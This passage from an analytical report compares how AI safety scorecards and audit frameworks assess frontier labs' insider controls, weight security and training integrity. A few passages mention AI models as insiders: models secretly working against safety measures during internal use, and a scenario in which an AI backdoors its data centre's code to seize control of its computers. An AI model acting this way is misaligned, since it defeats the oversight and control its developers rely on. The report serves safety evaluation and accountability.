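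FLI's background notes on Chinese law also list training-data provenance logs, a training-integrity control, among the measures that national rules put into practice. These logs do not appear on the risk treatment sheet, where FLI treats China's binding national rules as not applicable.

### Internal use, executives and incidents

The panel also sees some evidence relevant to insiders from other sources. Three of the survey questions concern internal deployment, in which employees may use a model long before customers can. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to internal use. The testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which means many employees had access to a powerful model before outsiders had finished checking it. FLI recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment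 before broad use begins.

One indicator under Existential Safety covers technical controls for detecting and preventing misalignment during internal use. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The indicator covers the AI system as a possible insider, but not an employee who instructs the system to do something improper. Logs kept to address one of these problems might still help with the other.

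The risk governance sheet has more on senior leaders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. FLI wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. FLI could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of the executives. These findings are useful for judging whether executives might bypass procedure, but they concern safeguards and releases. An executive who ordered a quiet change to a post-training data set might never have to bring it before such a body.

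Security failures could also affect a grade after they occur. The new incident indicator covers publicly reported cases in which a company's products caused, or could have caused, serious harm. A tampered model that injured customers would presumably count if the tampering came to light, but an undetected secret loyalty would not lower any grade.

### How far insider controls could move the grade

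Suppose a company with no insider controls introduced excellent ones and published the details, so reviewers raised its mark in this area from F to A. The effect on its overall score would depend on weights that FLI doesn't publish, but it can be calculated for different assumed weights.

| How reviewers weigh insider controls | Rise in Safety Frameworks score | Rise in overall score |
|---|---|---|
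| As a third of risk treatment, with the four indicators equal | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| As all of risk treatment, with the four indicators equal | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| One reviewer out of seven grades the domain on nothing else | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Every reviewer grades the domain on nothing else | 4.00 | 0.67 |

The first row is already generous, because containment as a whole, including defences against outside hackers, makes up roughly a third of risk treatment. The last row is a theoretical maximum. Under any of the first three assumptions, the improvement would be too small to change the order of the top four companies. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27, and Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69.

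The overall letter grade is more sensitive, because some companies are very close to a boundary. Anthropic needs only 0.04 more for a B-. On the weights in the first row, its insider controls would have to improve by nearly three full letter grades to add that much. But if the panel's average for its safety framework rose by 0.3, the distance from a B- to a B, its overall score would reach 2.71, enough for the higher grade. A similar rise in any other domain would have the same effect, so a better overall grade would not show that Anthropic had become more secure.

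### The case for a panel

Experts can weigh evidence that a checklist misses. SaferAI gave Amazon its 90% for precise security measures that don't cover what an authorised employee might do. A reviewer who can choose the weights could decide that this omission matters more than the precision and give a lower grade.

The panel can also consider events outside a company's framework, such as OpenAI's admission about internal use. A grader limited to the framework could see a process for testing models but not when outsiders finished the tests. FLI's reviewers also compared what executives say about safety with how their companies lobby, and found a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. That comparison might help someone judge whether a company would resist pressure from its own leaders.

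Comparing the companies side by side also helps reviewers notice patterns they could easily miss by grading each framework on its own. They noticed that the leading developers had all weakened earlier promises to pause, and that several had made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. One reviewer saw a danger in this combination, since each company can point to the others as a reason to relax.

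The panel can also use its discretion to respond to new threats without waiting for new criteria. If evidence emerged that an employee had planted a backdoor in a frontier model, reviewers could give training integrity far more weight in the next edition.

### What readers cannot see

Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers have used their discretion in this way, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, sets no weights within a domain and publishes only a selection of comments. Readers can trace Amazon's 90% to a passage in its framework and follow it through SaferAI's arithmetic, but they can't tell how much reviewers considered security, if at all, when they gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-.

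Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- since the previous edition, although FLI's sheet had less detail on Anthropic's access controls and one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have given the company credit for its new commitment to a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. Trager's arrival on the panel could also have shifted the average. The published material does not show which of these mattered, or whether any reviewer considered insiders.

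FLI's published material suggests that security received little attention. Its summary of the panel's views on safety frameworks deals mostly with pause commitments, thresholds and decision-making authority. The only remark about protecting models from attackers is the praise for Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels. FLI's recommendations to each of the nine companies don't include improving the protection of model weights or controlling who can change training data, code or objectives.

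The choice of reviewers may be part of the reason. Their published biographies list specialities in machine learning, AI governance, ecological risk and public advocacy, but none lists information security. AI safety experts may well know how a malicious insider could alter a model, but judging whether a lab's permission system would stop that person takes different experience. FLI acknowledges that its panel cannot cover every relevant field and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

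Confidentiality is partly justified because AI researchers often depend on the companies for model access, funding or jobs for their students, and may grade more frankly if they are anonymous. But FLI could protect reviewers' identities and still publish exact domain scores, the number of reviewers in each domain and an anonymous list of their grades, which would show how much they disagreed. It could also ask each reviewer for rough weights and publish the averages to show how much risk treatment counted. A separate grade for security would be more useful still, even if the reviewers had to mark several companies "not enough evidence".

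## How AI Lab Watch scored security against the strongest attackers

AI Lab Watch made security a separate category worth 12% of a company's overall score, about twice the weight it had in SaferAI's ratings. Zach Stein-Perlman chose the actions he thought companies should take, collected public information on what each company was doing, and set the weights and marks himself. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores date from that summer.

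On the site's front page, Stein-Perlman calls the marks and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. In his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great" about the numbers but thought them much better than nothing. One reader replied that it was silly to base a score on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

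### The scores of July 2025

AI Lab Watch (2025) gave seven companies these marks, up to date as of 13 July.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
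| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

A perfect security score would have raised OpenAI's overall score from 17% to 29%, enough for first place. The security scores Stein-Perlman actually gave contributed 0.6 of Google DeepMind's 21 points and less than 0.4 of Anthropic's 27. A later copy of the page, with a notice that he had stopped maintaining it, has the same seven security scores, although a few other scores had changed by several points.

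### What the security category demanded

Stein-Perlman wanted each company to be ready, "by the time AI massively boosts R&D", to protect its weights and code from the most capable state institutions, even if those institutions made the theft a top priority. RAND's SL5 assumes the same attacker. He was grading preparation for that attacker, so a 0% means he gave the company no credit for it. A company with that score might still be able to protect its weights from competent criminals today.

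He had explained his reasoning in October 2024, in AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*. He considered security this strong expensive and not yet needed, so he asked only that companies be able to put it in place quickly. He suggested rough figures of three months' notice, $10 billion to set it up, another $10 billion a year to run it, and a 75% slowdown in research. He expected AI to do much of the software work by then, and thought companies should start with slow physical work such as building or retrofitting data centres. In a later post on AI Lab Watch, he reported security specialists' impression that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

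His main worry was that if rivals could immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research, its developer couldn't put much effort into safety without falling behind them. He left research secrets out of the requirement because he thought the weights mattered more and were easier to protect. Extreme secrecy about ideas would also stop staff from talking to people outside the lab, which could hurt their ability to think clearly.

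The category's description doesn't mention insiders, but they are relevant because the attackers it considers include intelligence agencies, which can recruit or coerce employees. The security practices Stein-Perlman listed in 2024 include two aimed at employees: access controls that require several people to agree, and government help with vetting staff.

He treated AI systems as possible insiders in the category "Scheming risk prevention", where he graded companies on how well they prepare to catch models that secretly work against their safety measures, especially during internal use. The best score in that category was 8%. His 2024 post describes a form of insider tampering in which an AI puts a backdoor into the code running its own data centre and gains control of every computer there.

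He wrote very little about training integrity. He argued for strong security as a defense against theft, and added in one parenthesis that some of the same measures would help against data poisoning and secret loyalties.

### Anthropic narrows its insider standard

Stein-Perlman also tracked changes in companies' security promises. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to apply its ASL-3 standards, including one for protecting model weights from theft, if a model reached certain capability thresholds or if the company could not yet show that the model was well below them.

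On 14 May the company issued version 2.2 of the policy, which amended a footnote about insiders. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the amendment changed this to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

The word "sophisticated" here applies to employees who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights", regardless of their skill. Unlike the old text, the new text excluded an engineer with such access who wanted to sell the weights. It also excluded anyone working for a foreign state, even if unskilled.

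Eight days later, Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections alongside Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them.

Stein-Perlman called the exclusion dubious and thought it probably applied to many employees. Many outside attackers can hack an employee's account, so a lab vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. He presumed that Anthropic made the change when it did because it could not meet the old standard and would soon have to.

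Greenblatt (2024) made a longer criticism on 23 May 2025 in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a running thread by an AI safety researcher. He wrote that outsiders did not know what share of the staff could get this access, and that Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" covered. He guessed that it meant everyone able to work on the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of technical employees. He added that staff who understand security often judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, and that they have less ground to complain once the standard no longer covers them.

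Anthropic called the revision minor. According to Greenblatt, the company argued that theft contributes little to the two dangers that trigger ASL-3: models that help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, and models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the argument about weapons but rejected the one about research, because a less careful developer or a hostile state could steal such a model and use it to speed up AI development considerably. Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down for giving no justification at all, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's account. Greenblatt also found no explanation of why the change came at the last minute.

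Greenblatt also worried that Anthropic might have broken its own policy before it changed the text. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met only the new standard, it was out of compliance for a time. Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. The public record supports the charge that Anthropic lowered the requirement just before it applied, but not that it broke its rules.

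Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same thread, argued in partial defence that a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches and honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that a published policy is useful largely because outsiders can comment on it in advance, which they can't do if the company rewrites it a week before it takes effect. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to this and suggested that companies commit to a period of public comment before any change.

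Anthropic's plans give some idea of who the exemption covers. In October 2024 the company published a non-binding list of measures it intended for ASL-3. Researchers would get tools that did not give them direct access to the weights, and nobody would keep permanent, high-privilege access. Employees who needed the weights would have to justify the request and get another employee's approval for temporary access. The list also included a structured insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks, and fake model weights as bait. Even a lab with all these controls could have a large exempt group, because an employee entitled to request temporary access would seem to count as a "sophisticated insider" under the 2025 footnote.

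The list has two measures against tampering: mandatory review of production code and records of where software packages came from. Neither mentions training data or reward rules. The dispute was only about whether the exempt employees could steal a model. But training a model means constantly processing its weights, so these employees probably also include many of the people best placed to alter one.

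Anthropic has since replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which centres on safety roadmaps and risk reports and has an appendix of notes on the ASLs. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. The update log's summaries of the four versions issued in 2026 don't mention insiders. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet, Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. The exemption still applies if these are the protections the company defined in May 2025.

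### Four companies' claims in August 2025

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. Their safety cases now relied partly on keeping the model weights away from extremists. In August, Stein-Perlman examined these claims in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He thought SL3 was appropriate for models of that time, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

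| Company | Claim about current security | Stein-Perlman's assessment | Plan for more powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime, with some insiders excluded | Adequate if true, but the exclusion is dubious | Protection against states at ASL-4, details to follow |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Credible, but too low | Up to SL4, once AI can fully automate AI research |
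| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", no attackers named | Probably slightly above SL2 | A higher standard, not yet written |
| xAI | Enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible | None stated |

He based these assessments on what the companies had published and his general knowledge of the industry, without inspecting anyone's systems. He said his estimate for OpenAI was a guess. For xAI, he argued that such strong security is unusual in any technology company and that xAI had offered no evidence of it. He noted that on the day xAI made its claim, reporters revealed that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. The leak doesn't prove that the weights were badly protected, but it raises doubts about how carefully the company handles data.

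Anthropic's claim also shows how easily readers can confuse the two scales. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, but Anthropic's ASL-3 by then excluded those who could do the most harm.

### Five zeros

The high standard suits the attacker Stein-Perlman fears. Any major intelligence agency would make it a top priority to steal an AI that could multiply the speed of research, and a lab that can stop only criminals would lose it. If labs were graded against each other, or against SL3, one of them could get a reassuring mark shortly before a state stole its weights. The high standard also gives labs an early warning, which is useful if strong security takes years to build. It also covers employees recruited by a foreign state, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out.

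But five of the seven companies score 0%, so the test shows little about how they differ. OpenAI and xAI are both in that group, yet a month later Stein-Perlman judged that one of them was probably above SL2 and that the other's claims were hardly believable. A company that moved from SL2 to SL3 might still score close to zero. Even the order of the top two is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind has 5% and Anthropic 3%, although Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states. Stein-Perlman found neither company's plan credible, and a two-point gap means very little when the marks are based on judgement.

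Companies may not be able to pass the test alone. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, and on the present path the industry will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. Stein-Perlman agreed that strong security requires coordination, because a company that adopted it alone would slow its development and fall behind competitors. A near-zero score therefore partly reflects the state of the whole industry. Individual companies can still prepare by publishing a plan or designing data centres they could secure later.

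A grader could keep the demanding goal and still give marks for progress towards it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) could be a basis for this. It is a first draft that sorts the requirements into ten families of controls and identifies where companies may need help from government. If the grader marked each family separately, a lab that vetted its staff and required two people to approve access to the weights would score above a lab that did neither, even if an intelligence agency could still defeat both labs' security.

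## Scoring companies on pledges and recommended practices

A company would find it harder to dismiss its own pledges than a standard set by someone else. If it scored 0% for security on AI Lab Watch, it could reply that it had never promised to withstand the most capable states. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, one of which was to protect their model weights, including against insiders. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published about keeping those commitments.

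Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The study came out in August 2025, but it counts only information the researchers had gathered by the end of 2024.

### The pledge and its three points

The companies' commitment on weights consists of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", and keeping the weights in "an appropriately secure environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

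The insider programme was supposed to match the protection a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This is a standard for preventing theft, so a company could meet it without checking whether staff had altered a training data set. It's also relative, so a company that guards its trade secrets badly could meet it by giving its model weights the same poor protection.

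Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Three of them cover the weights pledge and make up 10% of a company's overall score, with the insider programme accounting for about 3%. No other scorecard gives such a programme a separate mark. None of the 30 indicators covers who can change training data, code or objectives. Several cover "provenance", but they are about marking images and audio as AI-generated.

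A company earned a point only if it had published evidence that it was doing what it promised. Blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies all counted. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not, because the researchers wanted companies to control their own scores. For indicators about a particular model, the evidence had to concern the company's flagship model at the end of 2024, such as Amazon's Nova or Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers searched by hand, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator and reviewed the pages it linked to.

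Two of the authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the remaining 117 until they settled on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues call 75.6% agreement substantial, which is a little generous. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between that and 100%. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording, and they refined their criteria as disputes came up. The 75.6% covers all 30 indicators, so agreement on the three about weights may have been higher or lower.

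### Eight points out of 48

Sixteen companies could each earn three points for protecting model weights, or 48 in total. Together they earned eight points (16.7%), the lowest average for any of the eight commitments. The next lowest was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Five companies earned all eight points. The table also includes Meta, the only other company to score at least 60% overall.

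| Company | Secure environment | Insider programme | Limited access | Weight security | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 80% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 73% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 77% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 67% |

The five companies that scored any points earned 8 out of a possible 15 between them, or 53.3%, so even they had documented only about half of what they promised. The headline figures imply a slightly higher average, about 54% (17% × 16 ÷ 5), because of rounding.

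Besides Meta, the companies at 0% were Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Meta's overall score is the same as Amazon's, so readers can't tell from the totals alone that Meta got no points for protecting weights.

In the later conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues still report an average of 17% in the abstract but 22.9%, or 11 points out of 48, in the results section. The extra three points are probably Palantir's. A detailed table in the full version gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, all three points by default because the researchers did not believe it was developing frontier models. Yet both versions list Palantir among the eleven companies at 0%. The conference version drops limited access from its list of indicators that three or fewer companies met, which would make sense if Palantir was counted as a fourth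 company meeting it, alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

If Palantir's points count, only ten companies score zero, and the one company with full marks has no frontier model to protect. The 17% figure is more informative because every point in it is based on something a company published. The weights pledge has the lowest average whether or not Palantir's points count.

Default points also inflate the best result in the study, an average of 92% for watermarking. Many companies earned those points because they make no models that produce images or audio. But the companies that make such models averaged 84%, so most of the gap between watermarking and weight security is not due to default points.

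### What counted as evidence

Anthropic earned the only point for an insider programme because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that one existed as part of the ASL-2 security standard. The claim is self-reported and does not show whether the programme is "robust", as the pledge requires. Anthropic could have kept this point even after excluding sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, because the indicator tests only whether a programme exists.

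Anthropic missed the point for limited access because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. OpenAI earned the point by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Microsoft earned it for controlling access to its AI technology and logging requests to spot unusual ones.

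Google's point for limited access is hard to reconcile with Cohere's zero. Cohere had said that only authorised employees who need cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their role can use them. The researchers objected that securing infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. Yet Google got its point for giving access only to staff with a business need, the document cited for this is about how the company protects its production services, and the researchers' explanation doesn't mention weights. The average would have been 15% if Google had lost its point, or 19% if Cohere had earned one. The industry scores poorly either way, but the difference between Google's 33% and Cohere's 0% depends on a debatable reading.

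Inflection's zero is more revealing about training integrity. The company restricted access to its data and code, which an insider would usually need to tamper with a model, but it got no point because it didn't mention weights specifically. The researchers scored it this way because they applied the pledge as the White House wrote it.

The researchers also gave Meta a zero on insider threat detection because it said it intended to implement it but offered no evidence of having done so. SaferAI gives credit for firm commitments, but these researchers were checking whether Meta had followed through on one it had already made. The same sentence about insider detection also appears as the reason for Meta's zero on limited access, which looks like a copying error. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to clients, but neither clearly disclosed using them in training its own models.

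OpenAI also scored zero for an insider programme. Beside that score, the researchers cite an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The company had presumably started to take insider threats seriously, but the study's rules did not allow points for press reports.

### From a zero to a broken promise

Wang and colleagues don't claim that the eleven companies broke their word, and they acknowledge that companies may have kept their pledges without publishing any evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. It was separate from the promise about weights and covered what models can do and what risks they pose. A company that ran an excellent insider programme and fully kept its promise about weights could therefore still score 0% if it published nothing about either.

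It is sensible for companies to withhold some details, since a full account of how they monitor staff would also help a dishonest employee avoid detection. The researchers accept that complete openness could weaken security, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more with little or no downside. This argument is convincing for disclosing that a programme exists, which is of little use to a thief, but less so for disclosing the details that would show whether the programme works.

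Some companies may never have owned a model that the pledge covered, in which case they had nothing to protect under it. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then available in the industry. By September, the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The researchers acknowledge that the commitment made little sense for companies that largely don't develop models.

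Meta is an awkward case for a different reason. The pledge covers proprietary and unreleased weights, but Meta let the public download the weights of its flagship, Llama 3.3, so nobody needed to steal them after release. Tampering would still have been a serious problem, because Meta could not have recalled downloaded copies of a model that an insider had altered before release.

The researchers may also have missed or discounted real evidence. They warn that companies often take down old documents or bury them several layers deep on their websites. Requiring evidence to relate to the flagship model can also lower the scores of large companies in particular. Amazon got a zero for insider detection because the researchers found "no evidence specific to Nova", but a firm of that size could easily have a programme that covers all its staff without naming any model.

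The zeros are therefore weak evidence that any particular company broke its promise, and much better evidence that the public had no way to tell. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did or to inform the public. Their suggestions include having signatories publish a report on their actions six months after making a pledge.

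Companies' own accounts don't settle whether they met their commitments. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers. They also reviewed progress statements from eight of the companies and sometimes disagreed with a company's claim to have met a commitment. One company wrote "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models" but gave no proof, and that sentence could be true whether its safeguards were excellent or barely begun.

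### Berkeley's assessment of recommended practices

A company can also fall short of good practices it never promised to follow. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions an April 2026 assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, that measured Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. The assessment found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees and called for stronger documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of models after release.

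The practices probably come from Berkeley's own guidance, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which has a companion document on applying it retrospectively. In 2023, Berkeley researchers used an earlier edition to assess companies against NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

eWeek reports no scores from the 2026 assessment and no findings on security, access or insiders. Its summary is therefore no basis for ranking the four companies on insider threats, and the call for stronger "controls" could refer to something else entirely, such as monitoring how customers use a model.

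## How far a company's own account can be checked

Graders depend mostly on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish strong but poorly documented controls from detailed promises that a company ignores.

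### From policy text to independent audits

Some evidence is harder for a company to fake. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it could show about insider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The company | Which controls the company promises, and which staff they cover |
| Survey answers | The company, though the grader picks the questions | Whether the company says a particular control exists now |
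| System cards | The company | What tests it ran on one model, and whether outsiders took part |
| Press reports and whistleblowers | Journalists and staff | Controls that staff bypassed or leaders overrode |
| Security certificates | An outside assessor, within a scope the company helps to set | Whether access and approval rules worked in the systems assessed |
| Independent audits | The auditor, within an agreed scope | Whether the rules worked on the training systems, including exceptions |

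Policy text is the easiest evidence to produce, since a company can publish a promise before building anything. A false survey answer is slightly riskier because the grader chooses the subject and FLI prints the replies in full, so employees can see what their company claimed. But FLI's survey has no section on security, so no company had to say who can change its training code.

After a model's release, outsiders can repeat some of the tests in its system card (also called a model card). They can also notice when a card is missing. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The public has no similar way to notice that a company skipped an approval.

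Companies have much less control over journalists and whistleblowers. FLI says investigative journalism revealed practices that companies had not disclosed. An employee could report that a manager approved a change to a reward rule without proper review, something the company would be unlikely to admit in a policy document. But this kind of evidence turns up by chance. If nobody at a lab has complained, the lab may be well run or its staff may be afraid to speak.

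In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that AI developers obtain security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2, which involve an outside assessor, and usually list them on their websites. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over data and systems. Gomez and colleagues think certification strengthens confidence in particular technical claims, but they see little evidence that outside assurance extends to how a company governs itself or whether it follows its own safety framework.

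Independent audits rank highest because an auditor can examine records that the company didn't select for publication. How much an auditor can establish still depends on the access they get.

### One claim: two approvers for training code

Suppose a company states that "changes to training code need two approvers".

A reader can confirm that the company made this claim, see how firmly it is worded, and perhaps find gaps in it. The sentence covers code but not training data, so an insider acting alone could still poison a post-training data set. It also leaves open whether a manager can waive the rule. A reader can't tell from the wording whether the company enforces the rule.

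A certifier could look at the setting that blocks a change until two people approve it, then check a sample of past changes for the names of two approvers. This would be real evidence, provided the assessment covered the right systems, but a company might seek a certificate for the product its customers use and leave out its research systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training infrastructure comparatively exposed.

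Sampling is also much better at detecting carelessness than sabotage. If staff skip the second approval on 5% of changes, a random sample of 60 changes has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. A malicious employee may need to skip it only once, and if that is one change in 10,000, the same sample has a 0.6% chance of including it.

An auditor with access to the company's systems could check all 10,000 changes, because a program can read the approval records. The auditor could also find out who can switch the rule off, whether one person controls two of the approving accounts, and whether the second approver reports to the first. Comparing hashes would show whether the code that ran during training was what people had approved.

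After these checks, the auditor could say whether every recorded change in a given period had two approvals, and list any exceptions. The auditor would find it much harder to establish whether the second approver understood the change. The finding could also go out of date within a day if an administrator changed the approval setting. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the conditions their conclusions depend on, and those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions no longer hold.

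### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. AALs describe how thoroughly someone has checked a lab, unlike RAND's security levels, which describe how well it is protected. The costs given for the AALs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access the auditor needs | Can it detect deliberate deception by the company? |
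|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, an organisation chart, written statements about training | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the model's internals, samples of training logs and data, decision records, staff interviews | Not if it is sophisticated or long-running |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, detailed logs, authority to examine any system or decision | Mostly, unless people collude or corrupt the monitoring |
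| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Yes, apart from entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor might receive written assurance that the two-approver rule exists, which is only slightly better evidence than reading the rule in a policy.

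At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Staff interviews and decision records can show how people make decisions in practice, so the auditor might discover a team that routinely approves its own changes. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

AAL-3 is the first level that could expose most deliberate deception. The auditors can choose what to examine, read internal messages about safety and security, and watch major decisions as they happen. Someone other than the company pays them. But they still assume the monitoring tools work, so they could miss a false approval log if executives and the security team corrupted those tools together.

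AAL-4 is meant to withstand even that. Several independent teams verify the same facts and attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing theft or unaccounted computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying arms-control treaties and think governments would probably have to take part.

These levels concern deception by the company, not by an employee acting alone. Management would want the auditor to catch such an employee, so an AAL-2 audit with complete approval records might succeed. If executives ordered the change and hid it, an auditor would probably need AAL-3 or higher.

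In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that audits at these two levels can't reliably catch a company that is determined to lie. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could win auditing contracts, which makes this acknowledgement more persuasive.

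METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, had limited access when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let it query the final model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw reasoning and see updated answers to a questionnaire. This access is close to AAL-1, and none of it would directly show who had been able to alter the training code. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. OpenAI has published information about the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with outside testers, so readers can at least know that such limits exist.

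### Internal audit and its limit

A company could have its own staff do some of this checking. Internal auditors examine how an organisation manages its risks, and they report directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues say internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, which lets them check more deeply and continuously than most outsiders can.

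Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three layers. Model audits check for dangerous behaviour. System audits cover access controls and logging, and would include an approval rule for training code. Governance audits cover release decisions and the power to override controls, which matter most when the possible insider is an executive. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, because committees and decision rights change less often than models.

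In-house auditors reduce the risk of leaks because fewer secrets leave the company, but outsiders may doubt the auditors' independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists.

Internal audit is weakest when the insider threat comes from the company's leaders. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, who argued for internal audit at AI companies but doubted that auditors could stay independent in fast-moving firms led by their founders. The board approves the audit plan, so a founder who controls the board could keep a sensitive training run out of it. Internal audit might still deter an improper order, because more people would have to keep quiet about it. But if the reports go only to the board, a grader can confirm little more than that the company has internal audit.

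### Keeping details secret while publishing a verdict

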